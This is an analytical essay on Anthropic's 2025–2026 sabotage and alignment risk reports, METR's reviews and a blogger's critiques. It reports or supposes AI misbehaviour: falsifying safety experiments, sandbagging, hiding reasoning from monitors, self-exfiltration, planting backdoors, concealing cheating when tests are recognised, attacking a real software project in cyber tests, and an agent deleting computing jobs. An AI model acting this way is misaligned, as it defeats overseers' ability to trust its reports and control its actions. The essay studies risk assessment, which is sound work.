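Anthropic (2025) began the series with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with a model.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task to keep hidden. When it wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

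The company then applied these claims to nine pathways to harm. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, says the team defended a few dozen small claims and wrote a couple of pages for each pathway on how they fitted together. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible. It said it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability.

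Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, kept the rating but changed the argument. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, so the limits of its abilities were less reassuring. The report concentrated on a threat close to scheming, a model with "coherent misaligned goals" that it would pursue across many situations while preventing their discovery. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce such goals, that its tests had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason silently and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

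In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview by asking whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, a simpler division than METR's means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but rated the risk higher than for earlier models because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more independently. The February report had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update excluded honest mistakes and covered only harm from misaligned actions, whether or not the model intended the harm.

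| Date | Main model | Pathways | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

Anthropic does not state a probability for any of the ratings. The April update does give an example of how much harm the company has in mind, which is raising the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least half (from 2 percent to 3 percent, for instance).

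### What METR agreed with and what it doubted

Anthropic gave METR unredacted versions of the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report to review. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, first in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and then in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the second review, METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but thought more analysis would help in places.

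METR worried that a model might reason its way to a misaligned action without leaving any visible trace. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from reading what its models wrote as they worked. The company had conceded in the pilot that Opus 4's training probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. If so, that training could partly explain the absence of bad reasoning from its written work. Anthropic answered that Opus 4 would still have to reason openly to carry out complex sabotage, even if it didn't write down every consideration.

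METR also doubted how much the alignment tests could show if a model recognized them. The problem became more obvious during METR's review of the pilot, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 proved good at recognizing tests. Anthropic added a footnote calling this a warning sign and did not extend the pilot's conclusions to either model.

METR could accept the rating despite these doubts because several reasons supported it. A model too unreliable to complete a complex sabotage plan poses little risk of that kind, even if its test results are worthless. But as models improve, this reason becomes weaker and the doubts matter more.

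Anthropic's company-wide February report included a separate section on AI models that automate research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low.

### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic published its second company-wide report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report covers the period up to July 15 and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing its AI development in general.

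The report lists eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or deliberately undermine particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model by planting backdoors in code or by poisoning training data. It could copy itself out of the company and operate elsewhere, or keep unauthorized copies running inside. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

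*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definitions and claims that connect these pathways to the rating. Under these definitions, misalignment is a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a specific context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for Claude. Misalignment need not be observable, so silent scheming counts even when the output looks harmless.

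Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if it has reason to think that it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment occurs under conditions narrow enough for the company to have missed it. The report adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment:

risk = Σ Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

Here P is the probability that misalignment of kind i occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm the company fails to prevent. The table shows how the report's numbered claims fill in the formula.

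| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

It is unclear where a schemer belongs in this table. As thezvi points out, the context in "context-dependent" could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test. Such a model might constantly look for opportunities but rarely act on them. Its misaligned computation would then be pervasive, while its behavior would look context-dependent. Behavioral tests could miss it, although under the definition they should detect pervasive misalignment.

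Claim 1, the central claim, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately defeat the oversight the company relies on. The evidence is that models did poorly in tests of reasoning silently, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if it were false, because finding no sign of severe misalignment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it.

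Like the event tree in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, the formula can mislead if the analyst estimates each factor separately. Suppose 10,000 models have all passed the company's checks. Claim 1 is true of 9,000 of them, meaning they lack strong covert capabilities. If 1 percent of these are pervasively misaligned and the safeguards fail against 30 percent of the misaligned ones, there are 90 misaligned models and 27 failures. The other 1,000 have strong covert capabilities. If 10 percent of these are misaligned and the safeguards fail against 90 percent of the misaligned ones, there are 100 misaligned models and 90 failures.

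The safeguards fail against 117 of the 190 misaligned models, or 62 percent, and the formula should use this figure instead of the 36 percent average chance of failure across all 10,000 models. thezvi objects to Claim 6 on similar grounds. If a model is pervasively misaligned and the company doesn't know it, the company's checks have already failed, so the safeguards are less likely to work.

### One falsified experiment

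Undermining safety research is an example that shows how the whole argument works. Suppose Anthropic asks Claude to test a new tool for finding hidden goals in AI models. The tool doesn't work, but Claude edits the results so that it seems to, and Anthropic then relies on the tool to check the next model.

Claude might have edited the results only to look successful. This would be a known kind of misalignment, since Anthropic has seen its models take improper actions to get past obstacles to a task. It argues that the expected harm is low because such behavior serves the assigned task and isn't part of a larger plan. In this example, however, the company ends up with a useless tool whatever Claude's reason was. thezvi criticizes the report for focusing on models that mean to do harm, when much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental.

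Claude might instead want weak oversight, and falsify safety experiments whenever it could. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for four reasons. Similar earlier models showed no sign of it. Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so in obvious ways. Severe misalignment is unlikely to appear for the first time after training. The company's alignment assessment also gave such misalignment many chances to appear.

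A third possibility is that Claude falsifies results only when a tool might expose Claude itself. Such occasions would be rare, so past experience provides less evidence about them. Anthropic is less confident about this case and relies partly on the fact that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe this way.

The company then considers whether it would prevent the harm. It argues that a model would probably have to falsify results several times to do serious damage, that many of these attempts would happen where the company was watching, and that it would notice at least one and act. If the model needs 20 falsified results and each has an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the company has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the model needs only one, the chance is 10 percent. The chance of discovery would be lower still if the model could tell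 which work nobody was checking.

Staff also have to discover the problem in time. They can repeat the experiment if they find it within a week, but if they have already used the faulty tool to approve a new model, they have to reconsider that model too, and any research it has done.

A model that holds back effort is harder to catch because there may be no false result to find. Anthropic argues that holding back effort is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that the company might still catch a model doing it. thezvi agrees about deliberate underperformance but doubts that Anthropic would notice a model that was merely unmotivated.

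### Why the rating changed

On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an earlier risk rating of very low for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. The August report raised the rating to low, mainly because Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models from July 25 to 28. Ten of the runs led to a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

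These tests took place after the period the report covers, and Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but said it was raising the rating because it had become less certain. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the same reason for keeping the rating at low.

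Anthropic's own definition of risk seems to require the increase, which Anthropic presents as a precaution. The report defines risk as expected harm, which should include the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a company's argument implies a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is. The overall chance is then about 0.6 percent, six times what the argument implies.

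A simpler argument also rules out a total of very low. The report separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone engineers, and Claim 8 rates the risk from the engineered kind as low. The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so, as thezvi notes, Claim 8 alone means it is at least low.

The rating stayed at low for Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic's automated audits found less misaligned behavior overall in that model than in Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it thought they would do little harm.

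### Whether the list of pathways is complete

In Claim 7, Anthropic says its threat modeling is sufficient. It argues that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has a strong case for each pathway that the harm is unlikely or that the company would catch it. This is a reasonable way to organize the work, but it can't show that no pathway is missing.

The list of pathways has changed with each report, mostly because the scope changed. After the pilot, Anthropic dropped a pathway in which a model leaks company secrets. It had been least able to rule out this pathway, but had also judged it the furthest removed from catastrophe. The April update left out harm at other developers and in governments because Mythos Preview was not generally available. Anthropic restored both in August.

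The attack that raised the rating fits the list poorly, because its target was neither an AI developer nor a government. The company's policy does not treat cyberattacks as a separate catastrophic threat. thezvi accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough to qualify by itself, but thinks the company has to deal with cyberattacks in practice.

He also argues that success against the eight listed pathways is weak evidence of success against unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defenses with the list in mind. The eight would be representative only if they were like a held-out test set, examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it fairly.

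Anthropic could estimate how many pathways it has missed by having two teams compile separate lists. Suppose each team finds eight pathways, and six appear on both lists. The teams have found 10 between them, and because each found three-quarters of what the other found, the estimated total is about 11. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But the true total could be higher, because both teams might overlook the same pathways, especially any that only a more capable model would find.

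### Relying on what nobody has seen

Like the official analysts and Team B in 1976, Anthropic has to decide what missing evidence means. Its argument is better than Team B's because it tests whether its models could hide the evidence. In February it also argued that if a model had learned to wait for months without doing anything suspicious, earlier and clumsier models would probably have failed in ways that gave a warning.

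The continuity argument is strongest when each model differs only slightly from the last. Anthropic said in February that it can't vouch for all future models, and in April it gave the argument less weight because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than usual. Small chances of error could also add up. If each new model has a 2 percent chance of being misaligned in a way the company misses, the chance that this happens at least once in ten models is about 18 percent.

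thezvi expects some changes to be sudden. A model that understands that a plan would fail won't try it, and may start only when it becomes able to succeed. Its behavior could then look safe through several generations and change abruptly, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

An experiment in the August report also complicates the claim that misaligned models are easy to spot. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. The resulting model cheated more on impossible programming tasks, but it cheated much less when researchers described the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that passing the test meant not cheating. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. Without any mention of a reward or a grader, it still looked fairly well aligned. Anthropic created this behavior on purpose, so the experiment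 isn't evidence that ordinary Claude models behave this way, but it does show that a misaligned model can pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

The company's records have gaps too. In one incident, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of the agent's reasoning or actions. Anthropic learned of the incident from the damage, and a schemer that did no visible damage would have left even less evidence.

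Claim 1 will need frequent retesting. In 2025, Opus 4 could not keep a side task out of its written reasoning. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no long-term strategic deception, but such a finding is less informative the better a model is at these skills.

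### A defender that built the adversary

Anthropic trains Claude, so it can remove a cause of misalignment before it has any effect. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic checked whether its training tasks could reward a model for seeking power. The tasks that were scored all got 18 or less on a scale from 0 to 100.

But Claude Opus 4.5 assigned those scores. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which raised concerns about the company's alignment assessment. AI can check far more material than a company's staff could read, and Claude's criticism suggests these reviews can be useful. Still, if Claude models shared a hidden goal or a blind spot, the reviewer might have it too.

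Anthropic also sells the model that its reports treat as a possible adversary, so it earns money if the model stays in use. It defines the threat, collects the evidence and chooses the rating, whereas the nuclear industry could only comment on the attacker that the NRC specified. In its company-wide report of February 2026, Anthropic said that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test, partly because continuing to develop AI kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but the same reasoning could justify continuing at almost any level of risk that the company was willing to call low. The August report also changed the wording of some thresholds that models must not cross without stronger protections.

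The company's main answer is outside review. Anthropic chose METR to review the pilot and asked METR to comment on the redactions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of its board, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust's members have less stake in sales than the company does. But according to thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report, the first in which the company raised its rating.

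Anthropic has also disclosed much that makes it look bad, including the deleted jobs and errors in its training and monitoring, and it chose a worse rating than it thought its arguments required. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have done neither. This is good evidence that the reports were written sincerely, but sincere people can still too easily accept an argument that lets their company carry on. An outside reviewer with the power to change the rating would be a better safeguard against that, but Anthropic's reviewers can only comment on it.
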